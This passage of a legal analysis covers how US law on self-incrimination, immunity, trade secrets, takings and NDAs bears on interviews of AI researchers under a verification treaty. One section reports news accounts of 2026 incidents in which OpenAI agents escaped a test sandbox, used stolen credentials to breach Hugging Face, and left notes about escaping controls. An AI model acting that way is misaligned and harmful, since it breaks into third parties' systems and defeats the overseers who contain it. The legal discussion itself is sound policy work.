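The privilege also covers only criminal liability. After L.O. Ward reported an oil spill in Oklahoma, as the law required, the Coast Guard used his report to impose a $500 penalty. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that the penalty was civil, so the privilege did not apply. Drafters of an AI statute could therefore set only a modest civil fine for letting agents launch runs without approval. A researcher's admission that she had done so would then not incriminate her under that statute, and officials could compel it without offering immunity. She could still refuse to answer if the same facts pointed to a crime, such as hacking or fraud.

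### The 2026 incidents

AI researchers have some reason to worry about other crimes. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing, with reduced safeguards, how well its models could break into computer systems. According to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the models escaped their isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, later found that OpenAI's agents had compromised two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as May 13, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

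By early August, fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that METR, the research organisation whose findings Hawley cited, had not determined when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour.

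California then filed a civil suit accusing OpenAI of deliberately testing risky models in an unsafe environment and misleading the public about its safeguards. According to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP that summarises NBC News, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but that the company made only 27 public.

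These inquiries target a company, and neither a Senate letter nor a civil suit can send anyone to prison. But people at the company set up the tests, and Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the Korea Times that switching off safeguards "is a human decision". The main federal hacking law mostly punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without authority. That hardly describes a researcher who expected the agents to stay in their test environment, but it comes closer to describing someone who watched them get out and let them continue. A witness needs only a reasonable fear of prosecution to claim the privilege, so a careful lawyer would probably tell anyone who worked near those tests to claim it, including people who did nothing wrong.

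Treaty interviewers could easily run into this problem. Asking whether AI agents launched their own training runs is close to asking whether anyone was monitoring them, and a researcher may not know which other investigation will use her answer.

Fear of a lawsuit would not entitle a researcher to refuse to answer. As a defendant in a civil case, she could decline to answer questions that might incriminate her, but the jury could hold her silence against her, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976). A criminal jury may not do that.

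### How immunity works

The government can overcome the privilege by granting use immunity, which bars prosecutors from using a witness's compelled testimony, or evidence derived from it, against the witness. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), witnesses who had been offered use immunity still refused to testify to a grand jury about a dentist suspected of helping young men avoid the draft. They wanted immunity from prosecution for anything they described. The Supreme Court held that use immunity was enough because it left them no worse off than if they had stayed silent. If the government later prosecutes such a witness, it must prove that all its evidence came from a source independent of the testimony.

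Prosecuting someone who has testified under immunity can be very hard. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran, in hearings shown on national television. A jury later convicted him, but in 1990 an appeals court set the convictions aside because his testimony might have influenced the witnesses at his trial. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

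Inspectors' reports will not be televised, but officials in two governments may read them. Prosecutors could protect a future case by filing the training logs and their other evidence with a judge before the interviews began, and by keeping criminal investigators away from the answers. An FBI agent accompanies every Chemical Weapons Convention inspection team, but having one at these interviews would undermine that separation.

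Federal agencies grant immunity under sections 6001 to 6005 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2009). For each order, an agency needs the Attorney General's approval and must judge that the testimony may be necessary to the public interest and that the witness has refused or is likely to refuse to testify. A witness under such an order cannot rely on the privilege against self-incrimination. The immunity does not cover perjury or false statements.

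This law does not cover chemical inspections. Only executive departments and certain named bodies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, can use it, and the treaty organisation in The Hague is not among them. The Commerce Department, which escorts the inspectors, does qualify. However, the law applies only to proceedings in which the agency can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath, and Commerce cannot do either during an inspection. Stockton recognised part of this problem in 1992 and suggested amending the definition of a proceeding to include inspections by the international organisation.

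Having an American official ask the questions would largely answer Yoo's objection, and this arrangement would be simpler for AI. If that official could also subpoena the researcher and put her under oath, the interview would be an ordinary agency proceeding with foreign observers.

If inspectors interviewed 30 people at one company four times a year, the Attorney General might still have to approve up to 120 immunity orders for that company alone. Congress could avoid this by making immunity automatic for anything a person says in a compelled treaty interview. Some older regulatory statutes worked this way until 1970, when Congress replaced them with the present law, partly because witnesses could gain immunity that no prosecutor had meant to give them.

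### Fear of prosecution abroad

An American immunity order does not bind a Chinese court, and many researchers at American AI companies are Chinese citizens. These researchers might worry less about an American prosecutor than about what the inspection team's Chinese members will report to their government.

The US Supreme Court has mostly rejected attempts to refuse questions out of fear of foreign prosecution. In the 1990s the Justice Department subpoenaed Aloyzas Balsys, an immigrant living in New York, to ask what he had done in Lithuania during the Second World War. He refused to answer because he feared prosecution in Lithuania, Israel or Germany. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the Court ruled seven to two that the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination does not cover that fear.

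The majority left room for a witness to argue that a foreign prosecution was not really foreign. That argument might be available if the United States and its allies had passed similar criminal laws against offences of an international character, and the United States was granting immunity to collect evidence for other countries' prosecutors. An AI treaty could come unusually close to this situation, because it might require both countries to criminalise the same conduct and Chinese officials would routinely hear the answers. A court could still distinguish verification from gathering evidence for trials, but the treaty's drafters could settle the matter by having each government promise not to prosecute anyone on the basis of interview answers.

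In *United States v. Allen* (2017), a federal appeals court held that American prosecutors cannot use compelled testimony even if a foreign government lawfully compelled it. British regulators had questioned two London bankers, Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, about rigging interest rates, under a law that threatened them with prison if they refused to answer. The regulators later showed the testimony to another trader, who became a key witness against the two bankers in New York. The court threw out their convictions. So Congress probably could not avoid the privilege against self-incrimination by leaving it to the treaty's inspectors to compel answers.

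### Pressure from the employer

A company can also pressure its staff to talk by threatening to dismiss those who refuse. When a government does this to its own employees, their answers count as compelled. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), investigators told police officers suspected of fixing traffic tickets that they would lose their jobs if they refused to answer. The Supreme Court overturned their convictions because prosecutors had used the answers at trial.

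The Fifth Amendment restrains only the government, so a private AI company can normally fire a researcher for refusing an interview, and prosecutors can normally use what she says under threat of being fired.

That changes if officials are behind the threat. In the mid-2000s, federal prosecutors investigating tax shelters at the accounting firm KPMG pressed it not to pay the legal fees of employees who would not cooperate. The trial judge in *United States v. Stein* excluded statements by two defendants as coerced. In 2008 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of charges against thirteen people because the government was responsible for KPMG's decision to cut off their fees, which interfered with their right to a lawyer.

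A treaty interview could look similar. Suppose Commerce Department officials ask the San Francisco company to guarantee full cooperation, and the company warns its staff that anyone who refuses will be fired. A judge might well decide that the government had compelled the answers. The researcher would then be protected, but she would find out only when a court ruled on the evidence, perhaps years after the interview. An AI statute should settle this in advance, either by giving immunity to staff whose employers require them to answer or by forbidding employers to require answers.

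### Lies and compelled speech

The privilege allows silence but does not excuse lying. Under section 1001 of title 18, a person who knowingly makes a false statement about something important, in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, can go to prison for up to five years, even if she was not under oath. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), federal agents asked a union official whether he had taken money or gifts from a company whose workers the union represented, and he falsely answered "no". The Supreme Court refused to make an exception for people who merely deny their guilt.

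A researcher's false "no" to a treaty inspector would probably be a crime too, because American officials authorise and escort the inspection. However, no court seems to have considered a lie told to a foreign inspector. If the inspection team were modelled on those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the FBI agent on it could testify about what the researcher said.

A researcher might also object that the First Amendment protects her from having to speak at all. The Supreme Court has barred states from forcing schoolchildren to salute the flag or drivers to display a state motto. But courts have long compelled witnesses to give evidence, and in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) the Supreme Court required journalists to testify to grand juries about crimes they had seen. Answering a factual question about last month's training runs is much closer to ordinary testimony than to reciting a pledge.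 The objection would be stronger against questions of opinion, such as whether she thinks her employer takes safety seriously, but inspectors don't need to ask those.

### Answering the question in San Francisco

Suppose Congress has made it a crime to let AI agents launch training runs without approval, and the researcher did so on four nights last month. An inspector asks her whether agents chose and launched her team's training runs. Her legal position depends on the kind of interview.

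| Her answer | Voluntary interview without immunity | Compelled interview with use immunity |
|---|---|---|
| A truthful "yes" | Prosecutors can use it against her | Prosecutors cannot use it, or anything it leads them to, against her |
| A false "no" | She commits a crime | She commits a crime, and immunity does not cover it |
| Silence | The law does not punish her | A court can jail her for contempt if she defies its order |

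A researcher whose answers could incriminate her should say nothing in a voluntary interview. The inspectors could still draw conclusions from her silence, because no rule stops a treaty body from doing so. If 28 of 30 people answered "no" and two declined, the inspectors would know whose logs to read first. This would not work for long, since the company's lawyers would soon advise everyone to decline.

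Immunity gives the researcher a good reason to tell the truth, and the treaty interviewers get their answer. But it protects only her. Prosecutors could use her admission against her manager, if he ordered the runs, and against the company. Someone suing her for damages could also use it, because the immunity statute covers only criminal cases. Congress could address that by barring reports of treaty interviews as evidence in damages suits, as it already does for National Transportation Safety Board accident reports in suits over plane crashes.

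The drawback is that some people who broke the rule would be harder to prosecute, including whoever was most responsible if the inspectors happened to name that person. That seems acceptable if the treaty's main purpose is to find out whether a country is complying, particularly as a government that wants to punish individuals can still rely on the company's logs.

The researcher in Hangzhou has less protection. Chinese criminal procedure law forbids officials to force anyone to prove their own guilt, but it also requires suspects to answer investigators' questions truthfully. China has no general equivalent of the American immunity order, but a 2018 amendment allows prosecutors to drop a case that involves major national interests if the suspect confesses voluntarily and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the country's highest prosecuting body, approves. Beijing could use this power to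 protect a researcher who admitted a violation to inspectors, but he would have to confess before knowing whether the approval would be granted.

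## Trade secrets and compensation for leaks

Use immunity would protect the San Francisco researcher from prosecutors, but it would not protect her employer, which might lose valuable information each time she answered a follow-up question. Almost any valuable business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner guards it and rivals cannot easily discover it by honest means.

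### What an answer gives away

An AI company's most obvious trade secret is its training recipe, meaning the order of the training stages and the methods and settings for each. Another is its data mixture, such as the proportions of computer code, mathematics and machine-written text. Unpublished results can also qualify, including failures, because a rival who knows that a method does not work can skip the experiment. How the company divides its chips between projects shows what it expects to succeed, although this information may be out of date within months.

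Even a bare "yes" to the question in San Francisco would show that the company trusts AI agents to choose experiments, which rivals would like to know. But a court is unlikely to have much sympathy for a company that claims its own rule-breaking as a trade secret. Inspectors could often accept narrower answers to the riskier follow-up questions.

| Inspector's question | What a full answer could reveal | A narrower answer |
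|---|---|---|
| Did agents choose and launch training runs? | How far the company has automated its research | Yes or no |
| Which runs? | How the company divides its chips | Run numbers, which American officials match to the company's log |
| What were the agents testing? | Training recipe, data mixture, unpublished results | A category from an agreed list, such as "data" or "training method" |
| How do the agents decide what to run? | The design of the automated research system | Whether a person can veto a run, and how often anyone did |

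Chinese inspectors would have to trust the American officials who match the run numbers, so they would probably want to check some themselves.

Inspectors can also give away a secret by asking a question. The Congressional Research Service's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States* (2026) describes a drug company's allegation that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revealed its manufacturing secrets to makers of generic drugs, partly by asking them for data on impurities and on the size of the drug's crystals. In January 2025 the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government, ruled against Vanda. The company had already published that information in a patent application, and the FDA had devised the other specifications in dispute. Vanda's appeal was pending in late November 2026.

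The ruling leaves open whether an official's question can disclose an actual secret. The same problem would arise if an inspector learned in San Francisco what to look for and then asked more specific questions in Hangzhou.

### Who may tell an inspector

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an owner sue anyone who improperly acquires, discloses or uses a trade secret. If the company has agreed to the interview, the researcher and the inspector do nothing improper, at least while they keep to the agreed subjects. If the researcher answers against the company's wishes, it could sue her for breaking her duty of secrecy. The Act exempts lawful activity by American government bodies, which should protect the host team. The researcher has no similar exemption, although the Act does protect employees who report wrongdoing in confidence.

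The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 poses a greater risk to the researcher. Section 1831 of title 18 makes it a crime to pass on a trade secret without authorisation, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. The maximum penalty for an individual is 15 years in prison and a fine of $5 million. Unlike section 1832, which covers ordinary trade-secret theft, section 1831 does not require prosecutors to prove that the accused intended someone other than the owner to profit, or that they intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. The benefit to the foreign government need not be financial, since the committee report on the bill mentions strategic and tactical advantages.

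In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former AI engineer at Google, of economic espionage under this section. He had copied files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while setting up a business in China.

The wording of section 1831 could cover a treaty interview, though an interview is very different from what Ding did. The researcher knows that the inspector works for the Chinese government. If she tells him how the agents changed the data mixture, she knows that his government will learn something useful, and her good motive is no defence. Prosecutors would still have to prove that she knew the information was a trade secret and that nobody had authorised her to share it. The charge would be harder to prove if the inspector came from a third country and worked for an international body, because such a body is not a foreign government, though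 she might know that its report would go to Beijing. The Justice Department requires a senior official to approve these charges, and an administration that had signed the treaty would be unlikely to approve them, but a later one might.

The researcher's legal safety therefore depends mostly on authorisation, which normally comes from the owner of the secrets. A company that consents to staff interviews has not clearly authorised every answer. If the company refuses and inspectors arrive with a warrant, she is in a worse position, because the warrant probably does not authorise her to volunteer her employer's secrets. The treaty alone would not protect her unless Congress had given it force in domestic law. A court order to testify probably would protect her. Congress could remove the doubt by treating anyone who answers a question the host team has allowed as authorised under every trade-secret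 law. The 1998 Act on chemical inspections has no such provision.

American officials in the interview room also face legal risk under the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905), which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn at work unless the law authorises it. An offender can go to prison for up to a year and must lose the job. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation can authorise disclosure only if it has the force of law and rests on a power that Congress granted. Internal guidance for the host team would not be enough. Without such authority, an official who helped a Chinese inspector understand a technical answer could be committing a crime.

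For chemical plants, the U.S. Congress solved this in section 404(b)(1) of the 1998 Act, which directs the government to give information to the treaty organisation and other member states as the convention provides. According to the Congressional Research Service, a bill on generic drugs in the present Congress would similarly authorise certain FDA disclosures expressly, so that they do not violate section 1905.

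Section 404 also exempts confidential business information from freedom of information requests. The government can still release it in the national interest. It must normally give the company 30 days' notice and hear its objections, but it judges those objections itself. An official who wilfully makes an unauthorised disclosure faces up to five years in prison. The section also applies to the treaty organisation's inspectors, but the convention gives them an immunity similar to a diplomat's, which only the organisation's director-general can waive. An inspector who leaked a formula would therefore be very unlikely to go to prison in the United States.

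### When forced disclosure is a taking

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The main case applying this rule to trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency data on the products' effects on health and the environment. The agency could use the data when it considered rivals' applications, and it could disclose some of it to the public.

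The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets are property. Whether the government had taken them depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed it for data that a company marked as secret, so a later disclosure could be a taking. Before 1972 there was no such guarantee. After 1978 the statute set out how the agency would use the data, and Monsanto accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its products. The Court interpreted "public use" broadly, and verifying a treaty would surely qualify.

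Stockton recognised in 1992 that the government could use the same reasoning for chemical inspections, and suggested amending existing regulatory laws to notify companies that the international organisation might learn their trade secrets. This notice would weaken any later claim that the companies had expected confidentiality.

This is less likely to work for AI. A pesticide company gets a licence in return for its data, but an AI company already owns its training recipes and needs no federal licence to train a model, so the government would have little to offer in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that raisin growers, by choosing to sell raisins, had accepted an order to give up part of their crop. The Supreme Court rejected this because selling raisins, unlike permission to sell dangerous pesticides, is not a special government benefit. In *Philip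 Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, which the state could then publish, because the right to sell cigarettes in the state was not enough in return.

Government lawyers would argue that permission to sell frontier AI is a government benefit that can come with conditions, as it is for pesticides but not for raisins. A licensing system created by Congress would strengthen that argument and their Fourth Amendment position.

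Rotunda argued more broadly that giving inspectors a right to enter private premises is itself a taking, however little they disturb. He relied on *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), which entitled a landlord to compensation for a small cable television installation on her building. The Supreme Court moved partly towards his view in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), when it held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms. But it made exceptions for government searches that comply with the Fourth Amendment and for inspections that are a condition of a licence. A treaty inspection with a valid warrant should fall within the search exception, so companies would have to base their claims on what the inspectors learned.

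An inspector's theft of a secret may not count as a taking, because a taking normally requires an act within an official's authority and theft is unauthorised. Crowell & Moring's *Does Government Disclosure of a Company’s Trade Secrets Amount to an Unlawful* (2024), a law firm's note on an earlier ruling in the Vanda case, explains that the company met this test because the FDA had been carrying out its statutory duties. The test may not be very strict. According to Fed Circuit Blog's *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States*, a federal appeals court found enough authority in a dispute over a radio spectrum licence even though Ligado alleged that the government had acted unlawfully. The court did not decide whether the licence was property. Neither case involved a foreign inspector, whose acts a court might not attribute to the United States.

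A company could not easily use the takings argument to stop an interview. The Fifth Amendment permits takings if the government pays, and in *Monsanto* the Court refused to block disclosure because the company could sue for compensation afterwards.

### The promise to pay chemical companies

Writing before the 1998 Act, Rotunda asked how an American company could prove its case against an inspector who had gone home, since it might be unable to subpoena him or see his notes. He thought the United States should bear that risk because it had let the inspector in.

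Section 103 of the Act largely follows his advice. It treats anything an inspector does under colour of the convention as an act of the United States for a public purpose. If a foreign inspector steals a formula, the company therefore does not have to argue about whether he was acting for the government.

The company must notify the State Department and wait at least a year before suing in the Court of Federal Claims. During that year, the department must pursue diplomatic and other remedies, and the deadline for suing is paused. In court, the government cannot plead sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody may sue it without its consent. The company needs enough evidence to support a finding that an inspector or an official of the treaty organisation took or divulged its proprietary information without authorisation. The government must then disprove the claim. This rule on evidence does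 not mention leaks by American escorts, although companies can also sue the government over the wrongful acts of its own officials.

If the government loses, it is supposed to recover the money abroad. An inspector whose acts made the United States liable faces sanctions for at least ten years. American banks may not lend to him, and the president must freeze any assets he has in the United States. Foreign companies that knowingly encouraged the leak face the same sanctions. A foreign government that knowingly encouraged it faces at least five years of sanctions, which the president can waive for national security reasons. The State Department must also refuse visas to inspectors who leaked deliberately, and to their spouses and young children.

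The Act's ten-year sanctions do not depend on intent. As worded, they could freeze the American assets of an inspector who accidentally left a notebook on a train.

No lawsuit under section 103 appears to have come to light. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), which reviews the first five years, reports that the United States had hosted 67 industrial inspections by February 2006. The inspections cost each company about $24,000 on average, less than half of what the bureau had expected. The review mentions no claims for lost secrets. Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) put the pace at about one inspection a month. The president must report to Congress every year on any company that claims to have lost trade secrets, but part of each report is classified, so a claim dropped during the year of notice might never become public. The Organisation for the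 Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a Confidentiality Commission, but it mainly hears disputes that involve member states, so a company would need its government's support.

There may have been few leaks. The Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of Congress, concluded in 1993 that verification would unavoidably put some trade secrets at risk but that companies could reduce the risk by preparing. In its current handbook, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells plants to identify their confidential information before inspectors arrive. Host teams then plan a route that avoids it or cover up equipment. Companies can withhold secrets relevant to the inspection if they can satisfy the inspectors another way. By early 2006 inspectors had taken no chemical samples at American industrial plants. The compensation scheme therefore appears never to have had a serious test.

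### Whether the scheme would work for AI

Host teams can cover equipment but not an engineer's memory, and a single sentence about a data mixture may be worth more than anything an inspector could see in a chemical plant. Interviews do have one advantage, which is that a recording would show exactly what the researcher revealed, though not whether the inspector passed it on. The Act tells judges to consider whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection, but AI companies often arrive at the same ideas independently, and government lawyers would point this out. The company might also discover the leak too late to sue. In the Vanda case, according to Crowell & Moring, the court dismissed part of the claim under a six-year time limit, although Vanda argued for more time. Leaked information could easily stay hidden inside a Chinese laboratory for longer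 than that.

Even with proof, someone has to put a value on the loss. Rotunda cites the usual rule, from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, that compensation depends on what the owner lost, not what the taker gained. Suppose the San Francisco company spends $500 million a year on training and its agents find a data mixture that cuts the cost by a fifth. After a leak, it still saves $100 million a year, but it loses its lead over its rivals. Two honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred about what that lead was worth. It was worth little if the rivals would have found the same mixture in three months, but the loss could be billions if the lead would have won the company a large share of the market.

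Courts can put a dollar value on stolen trade secrets. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld an award of hundreds of millions of dollars against a Chinese radio maker whose engineers had brought files from their previous jobs at Motorola. The court could start from Hytera's sales of radios that contained the stolen technology. A leaked data mixture would be harder to value, because it is one of many things that affect how well a model sells.

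The one-year delay before a company can sue would also matter more for AI companies than for chemical companies. A chemical company may use the same process for decades, while an AI company may replace its training recipe within the year. The sanctions might deter a Swiss chemist with savings in New York, but they would be weaker against a Chinese government employee, who has less to lose. Sanctions on Beijing would consist largely of restrictions on arms and technology that the United States already imposes, and adding more would probably wreck the treaty.

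The most serious gap arises if inspectors work for their own governments. Section 103 shifts the burden of proof when someone takes or divulges information "without authorization". CWC inspectors owe their organisation a duty of confidence, so an inspector who passes a secret to their own government plainly breaches it. Under a US–China treaty, reporting the answers to Beijing might be a Chinese inspector's job. A Chinese official could then pass the data mixture to DeepSeek, and the company in San Francisco might struggle to show that the inspector had done anything unauthorised. A treaty with such inspectors would have to limit what they may write down and report home, and forbid both governments to use that information for anything except verification.

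The whole-lab inspection proposal in AI Frontiers is much more relaxed about secrecy. It accepts that inspectors would see most of what a company does, but argues that rival states can get AI trade secrets anyway. Researchers move constantly between companies, publish papers and post breakthroughs on internal chat channels. Governments can bribe or coerce insiders, hack the companies, or smuggle in spyware through hardware suppliers. If one state raced ahead, its rival would soon obtain its methods.

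This argument is clearly right in part, as the Ding case shows. But theft is usually patchy, and a thief may not know which of the stolen methods still matter. An inspector with standing access to code and messages would have a complete and current picture, including the failures, and could ask somebody to explain it. The argument also doesn't improve a company's legal position. A secret that one rival has stolen can remain a trade secret as long as it is not generally known, and frequent leaks from other sources would make it harder to prove that an inspector was to blame. The argument is more persuasive for narrow interviews, which would add little to what a determined intelligence service could already learn.

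Congress could improve on section 103 fairly easily. The 1998 Act requires agreements for individual plants to list the data and areas that inspectors may not examine, and an agreement for an AI laboratory could list topics closed to questions. Congress also barred the treaty organisation from sending samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories, and it could similarly require recordings of interviews to stay in the country. Before each round of interviews, the company could file a sealed, dated description of its secrets with a court. The filing would settle later arguments about what the company knew and when. Inspectors could accept a ban on working for AI companies for a few years afterwards.

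Stockton's proposed administrative process for compensation claims would suit AI better than a lawsuit after a year of diplomacy. A panel with security clearances could hear a claim within weeks and award a sum from a fixed scale, based on how long the company could have expected to keep its lead. The awards would be imprecise, and companies with the most to lose would object that the top of the scale was too low. Congress cannot cap the compensation that the Fifth Amendment guarantees, so it could let these companies reject the award and go to court instead.

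## Nondisclosure agreements and whistleblower laws

A company that loses a trade secret in an interview can ask the government for compensation, but the researcher who gave the answer is personally bound by her NDA. She can breach it even if nothing she reveals is valuable enough to be a trade secret.

### What researchers sign

Most AI companies have new staff sign a confidentiality agreement before they start work. It typically covers everything non-public they learn on the job, including code, training data, experimental results, business plans and information shared in confidence by suppliers or customers. The duty normally continues after they leave. The agreement usually makes exceptions for public information and for disclosures the law requires, often on condition that the employee warns the company first. On a plain reading, a researcher would breach such an agreement by telling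 an inspector whether AI agents launched her team's training runs, even if she only answered yes or no.

Staff who leave may also sign an exit agreement, often in return for severance pay. Some of these agreements contain a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, which a truthful "yes" to an inspector could also break. In October 2026 a researcher who had resigned from Google DeepMind in Britain published a clause from his 2024 contract that, he said, "forbids any criticism forever". According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Google then told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who left. It also stopped putting lifetime restrictions in new contracts, but did not change existing ones. One employee doubted that the clause was enforceable but expected it to intimidate people.

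### What a breach costs

The quickest penalty is dismissal, since California employers can normally fire staff without giving a reason. A company can also sue for damages, but it would have to prove what a one-word answer cost it. An injunction is easier to get and could stop the researcher from giving a second interview, although it would come too late to prevent the first.

The researcher may fear losing her equity more than any of these. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. That is roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in shares that staff receive gradually and can sell only at certain times, so a researcher may have several years' salary tied up in the company. A foreign researcher on a work visa could lose her right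 to stay in the United States along with her job.

### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested (already earned) equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage that May, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity from people who refused to sign, and it released most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses. In July whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, to investigate whether the company's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators.

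OpenAI kept its ordinary confidentiality rules, and in the autumn of 2026 it fired three safety researchers. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI says that they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

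One of them, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt. He and Tomek Korbak, another of the three, say managers cited their use of disappearing messages as a reason for firing them. Whoever is right, a researcher who has heard this story will want written permission before she meets an inspector. The permission should cover how she may communicate as well as what she may discuss. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties at all.

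### When courts refuse to enforce an NDA

Courts do not enforce every confidentiality agreement. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court threw out a financial firm's confidentiality terms because they were so broad that they effectively barred a former trader from working in his field. Courts can also refuse enforcement on public-policy grounds, generally after weighing the employer's interest in secrecy against the public's interest in the information.

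In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying* (1972), the owners of an oil well hired a firm to survey it and made the firm promise secrecy. The surveyors found that the well ran under a neighbour's land and told the neighbour. A federal appeals court refused to make the firm pay for breaking its promise, reasoning that contracts should not help to conceal probable wrongdoing. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the appeals court that covers California ruled against Mary Cafasso, who suspected her employer of defrauding the government and had copied almost eleven gigabytes of its files. The court said that any public-policy exception would not excuse copying on that scale.

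The legal position of a researcher who answers one agreed question is much closer to the surveyors' than to Cafasso's. She could also argue that a treaty ratified with the Senate's consent is good evidence of American public policy, even before Congress passes implementing legislation. The company would reply that its NDA conceals nothing illegal. She would probably have a respectable case, but she would learn the result only after the company sued her, and winning would not necessarily get her job back.

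### Laws that override the contract

Several statutes and rules give employees firmer protection than this balancing does. Each limits who may hear the information and what it may concern.

| Law | Whom an employee may tell | What about |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act, section 1833(b) | Federal, state or local officials, or a lawyer, in confidence | A suspected violation of law |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | SEC staff | A possible violation of securities law |
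| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with power to act | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Government agencies, people in the company with power to act, or a "public body" holding an inquiry | A violation of federal, state or local rules |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | The US Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with power to act | A violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness, or a substantial danger that the company has failed to address |
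| EU whistleblower directive | The company, national authorities or EU bodies, and in some cases the public | A breach of listed EU laws, including the AI Act |

None of these laws names an international inspector or a foreign official as someone an employee may tell.

Section 1833(b) comes closest to removing the risk from trade-secret laws, because it protects the employee from both lawsuits and prosecution under them. It also allows her to tell an American official "indirectly". A lawyer might argue that telling a Chinese inspector qualifies, but that argument is weak because the inspector keeps the information for his own side. The section does not address contracts, so a company could still try to sue her for breaking her NDA.

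Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede people from contacting the SEC. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering firm KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning not to discuss the investigations without approval from the company's lawyers. The SEC had found no case in which the warning had stopped anyone from contacting the agency. The rule helps an AI researcher only if the company has misled investors, for instance by falsely telling them that it complies with the treaty.

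California's SB 53, the 2025 frontier AI law, is the only one of the American laws in force that is specifically about AI. It forbids contracts that stop a covered employee from making the disclosures in the table. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) notes that late amendments narrowed which employees are covered. The final text covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the San Francisco company's safety team would qualify, but the researcher who trains its models probably would not.

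Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code does cover the researcher, because it applies to employees in general. Of all the American laws, it gives her the best textual argument for protection when she talks to an international inspection team, because it uses the phrase "public body", although the legislature was surely thinking of American bodies. But the section does not stop employers from acting against staff who reveal trade secrets, and that exception could apply to most answers to follow-up questions.

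Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, and the Senate sent it to its health and labor committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee in support, and says severance agreements and NDAs discourage disclosures to the government. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

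The bill would stop a company from enforcing an NDA against someone who has made a protected disclosure. It would also protect people who assist in an "investigation or judicial or administrative action" connected to one. A court might count an inspection escorted by the Commerce Department as such an investigation if somebody had first reported a problem, but random interviews would not qualify.

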